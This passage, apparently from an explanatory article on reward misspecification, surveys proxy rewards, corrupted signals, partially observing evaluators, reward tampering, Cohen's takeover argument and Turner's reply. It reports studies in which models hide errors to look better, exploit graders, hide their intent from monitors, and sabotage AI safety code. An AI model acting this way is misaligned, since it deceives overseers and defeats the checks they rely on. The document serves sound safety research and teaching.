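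| Go to the airport and stay there | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the proxy keeps the traveller at the airport forever. This happens whenever the proxy reward for the airport is above about 0.99, even though 0.99 is less than 1% of the reward for the holiday.

The general formula for such a proxy is

$$\hat r(s)=(1-\beta)\,r(s)+\beta V^*(s),$$

where $V^*(s)$ measures how good the future looks from state $s$ under the best policy, and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion between reward and value. In the example, being at the airport is worth about 97 more than being at home, and $\beta=0.03$ is enough to make the agent stay.

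Potential-based shaping also uses the values of states, but it is safe because the agent gains a bonus only when it moves to a better state and loses it when it moves back. This proxy gives the bonus again every day the traveller stays.

Designers can make this mistake without writing the proxy by hand. Someone who compares two short clips of behaviour may favour the one that ends in a promising position. The standard method of fitting a reward model assumes that only the rewards within each clip influenced the choice. Marklund and colleagues prove that the fitted reward equals $V^*$ plus a constant if each clip shows a single move from the same starting state and there are enough comparisons. In the example, an agent trained on this reward would stay at the airport. Longer clips give a mixture of reward and value, which can fail in the same way.

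They prove only for the three-state example that such a reward leads to the worst policy. They expect similar failures where high rewards are hard to reach repeatedly and the steps leading to them are unpleasant but easy to prolong.

### When the signal is corrupt

Random noise in the signal averages out over many visits, but a fault like the one in the shower gives the same wrong reading every time. Everitt and Krakovna model this with a true reward $\dot R(s)$ and a corruption function $C_s$ for each state. The agent sees $C_s(\dot R(s))$ but is supposed to maximise $\dot R(s)$.

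If the reward signal can be corrupted in any way, no agent can learn to do well. Suppose the house robot sees a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.6 when it bakes a cake. Both readings may be correct, or the true rewards may be 0 and 0.4, with faults that produce the same readings. Every world has a counterpart in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption function changes so that the signal stays the same. The agent behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to $t$ over $t$ steps. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible policy. Knowing all the transitions doesn't help, because they are the same in both worlds.

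Limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough either. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of worlds in which the agent can go anywhere and stay there, most states have high rewards, and at most two give false readings. One agent maximises the signal, while a Bayesian agent treats it only as evidence about the true reward. In the worst case, both settle in a corrupt state and lose $1-1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, they lose 0.9 out of a possible 1. The Bayesian agent does no better because it cannot check which state is corrupt.

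An agent can check a state's observed reward if it can also learn about that reward from somewhere else. Suppose there are two states, at most one of which gives false readings, and the agent receives reports about both states in each. If both states' reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, the agent can be certain that they are right, because they could be wrong only if both states gave false readings. An ordinary agent, which sees only the current state's reward, would see 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and could rule out only one of the four possible reward functions.

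Suppose at most $q$ states corrupt the reward reports an agent receives in them. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it receives a report of that reward in a state known to be safe, or reports in more than $2q$ different states. With $q=2$, five reports are enough, because at least three are correct and agree. Reports can come from sources such as a supervisor's actions, occasional careful evaluations, and stories that reveal which outcomes people value.

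Once the agent has learned the true reward, Everitt and colleagues let it switch to UCRL2 with that reward function, and the usual regret bound applies. The assumption of a known reward is then justified, but only because the agent has already solved the harder problem of learning it. In their proof, the agent explores randomly until it has learned the reward. With 20 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 10, the bound on the length of this phase is about 350 quadrillion steps.

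The majority vote also requires that errors depend on where the agent is, as with a broken sensor. If a supervisor always overrates rooms that look tidy but have dirt under the carpet, the agent gets the same wrong rating wherever it is.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

People who compare a model's attempts can judge what they see correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of an episode and fill in the rest from their beliefs. Standard training then produces a reward for how good an episode looks to them.

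Suppose an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 5, a failure with a visible error message is worth −2, and not trying is worth 0. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure is worth −4 because it is harder to repair. If the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 90% chance that it never tried. The user therefore values an empty log at −0.4.

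| What the assistant does | True average value | How good it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Shows error messages | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hides error messages | 0.5 | 2.3 |

Training on this user's comparisons favours hiding the errors. With these numbers, it would not do so if the user thought an empty log was more than 50% likely to mean a hidden failure.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. If a successful installation normally produces no message, a suspicious user may assume the assistant did nothing. The assistant then learns to fill the log with details the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this behaviour overjustification, and they call the earlier one deceptive inflation.

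They prove that at least one of the two must occur when training leads to the wrong policy. Write $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ for how good a policy looks on average, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for how much the evaluator overestimates and underestimates it. Then

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

The trained policy looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so its value must be either overestimated more or underestimated less. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observations, and that the truly best policy isn't among the best-looking ones. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, which uses no separate reward model.

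If engineers know what the evaluator believes, they can include those beliefs when they fit the reward. In a small test with four settings, this method found the best policy in three, and the standard method found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the comparisons didn't fully determine the reward. For example, when an installation succeeds, the user sees the same message whether or not the assistant was ready to suppress errors, so engineers can't learn separate rewards for the two cases from any number of comparisons. In practice, engineers would also have to find out what each evaluator believes.

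### Why an agent might change its own reward

In reward tampering, the agent changes the process that produces the reward, rather than exploiting errors that were already there. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the implemented function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and 1.

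Write $\Theta_t$ for the reward function in force at time $t$ and $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$ for the reward it gives in state $S_t$. A standard agent at time $k$ maximises the signal it will receive,

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

and can increase this sum by changing $\Theta_t$. An agent that scores predicted futures with its current function instead maximises

$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Changing the function later doesn't alter these scores directly. It can still matter, though, because the agent's later actions will follow the new function. The result depends on whether the agent takes that into account:

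| Agent | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximises the future signal | Sets both rewards to 1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current function and anticipates that its later actions will follow any new one | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its current function and plans as if it would never change | Lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |

The second agent protects its reward function even though the function is wrong. The third accepts correction because it doesn't consider, when planning, how a correction would change its later behaviour. For the same reason, it doesn't protect a correct reward function from accidental changes.

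Everitt and colleagues rely on three premises about the reward function. First, it must be private, so that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, an agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Second, the function must depend on the state of the world and not on which function is in force. Third, for the second agent, the function must contain no information about how the world works.

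Using the current function also doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the function's input. If a camera counts the diamonds, the agent might put a photograph of diamonds in front of it. Michael Cohen argues in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that the proposed remedy for input tampering requires the agent to know how its environment works, which designers can't arrange in the real world. But Cohen thinks that an agent with a known reward function and a learned model of the world has no reason to change the function, because it never needs to model the function as something it could change.

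### The argument that the signal becomes the goal

An agent that doesn't know its reward formula has to work out what its rewards mean. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that this leads to tampering. Suppose people send a robot a reward whenever a room is clean. The robot could hypothesize that reward comes from clean rooms, or that it comes from whatever number arrives in its memory. Both hypotheses fit all the data as long as nobody interferes. If the robot finds a way to send itself a high number while the room is dirty, the high reward it records contradicts the first hypothesis but not the second, which no observation can contradict.

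Cohen's essay goes through the paper's six premises:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands what it can gain by learning and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It isn't strongly biased against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses has a low cost.
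5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

The first four premises give the agent a reason to test whether it can control its reward, and the fifth suggests that it can. The sixth matters because people would try to stop the agent. If it wants to secure its reward for a long time, it then has a reason to take control away from them. Cohen assigns probabilities to the ways people might avoid this outcome and arrives at a risk of at least 39% that advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe. That figure depends on personal estimates, including how likely each premise is to fail.

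The third and fourth premises seem easiest to violate. An agent that has seen only chess boards will probably assume that reward comes from winning, since a hypothesis about computer memory is much more complicated. The fourth premise depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose an experiment means giving up 10 units of reward for a 10% chance of finding a way to gain 0.3 more per step. The expected gain is 30 over 1,000 steps, which makes the experiment worthwhile, but over 50 steps it is only 1.5, less than the reward given up.

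*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proposes an agent that avoids the conclusion by design. According to Cohen's essay, the agent and a human operator would be sealed off together for each episode, which would end if anything threatened the seal. Under a formal assumption, the agent eventually learns that changing the outside world has no effect on its reward.

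### Do trained agents aim at reward?

These arguments concern agents that predict and maximise reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that training may not produce such agents. The essay considers methods that use reward to adjust a neural network directly, without a model of the world, making the behaviour that preceded the reward more likely. If a person presses a button whenever a robot throws away trash, training strengthens whatever led the robot to throw away trash. The robot may later understand that the button changes its network and still have no wish to press it, because training never strengthened any reasoning about the button.

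One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that training selects equally for anything that goes along with reward, such as tidying up, and that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who care only about that. Theorems showing that learning converges to the policy with the most reward don't settle the matter either, because they assume the agent explores thoroughly, and a real agent won't try everything.

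Cohen's essay replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to work out where the reward comes from and then pursue it. Cohen argues that an agent that learned this strategy would also use it elsewhere. Turner allows that varied training might strengthen reasoning about reward, but expects it to remain a secondary motive.

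Language models complicate Turner's argument because they learn about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reasoning about reward may already be present for training to strengthen. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might pursue something close to reward, such as the return on its current action. Such a model might be less likely to try to take over than one that seeks reward over the whole episode. The two would normally behave alike, so ordinary behaviour may not reveal which goal a model has.

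The agent steering the boat in the lagoon can exploit a flawed proxy simply because training strengthened circling, whether or not it has any concept of reward.

### Evidence from language models

Language models exploit loopholes in their tasks much more readily than they edit their own reward functions. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model changed this code in less than 0.2% of about 33,000 trials.

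In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the grader in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%) at a set of AI research tasks. On a broader set of software tasks, the figure was 8 of 1,087 attempts (0.7%). METR suggested that the rates differed because the model could read the scoring code in the research tasks. Knowing the formula for a proxy reward helps an agent plan, but it also shows the agent where the proxy differs from the intended reward.

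Monitoring can catch many of these cases. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used one OpenAI model to monitor another as it trained on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of a set of known exploits when it could read the other model's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then added the monitor's verdict to the proxy reward. With too much of this pressure, the model learned to satisfy the monitor by no longer mentioning its intention to exploit the tests, while continuing to exploit them.

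Learning to exploit graders can also affect how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave an Anthropic model information about ways to exploit graders and trained it on real programming tasks with known weaknesses, which it learned to exploit. When the researchers later asked it to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

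Preventing the exploits during training avoided this wider misbehaviour. Telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable reduced the misbehaviour by 75–90%. The researchers think this is because the model no longer associated exploiting a grader with being harmful in general. However, the model still exploited the grader in more than 99% of cases, so the grader still did not measure what the designers wanted.
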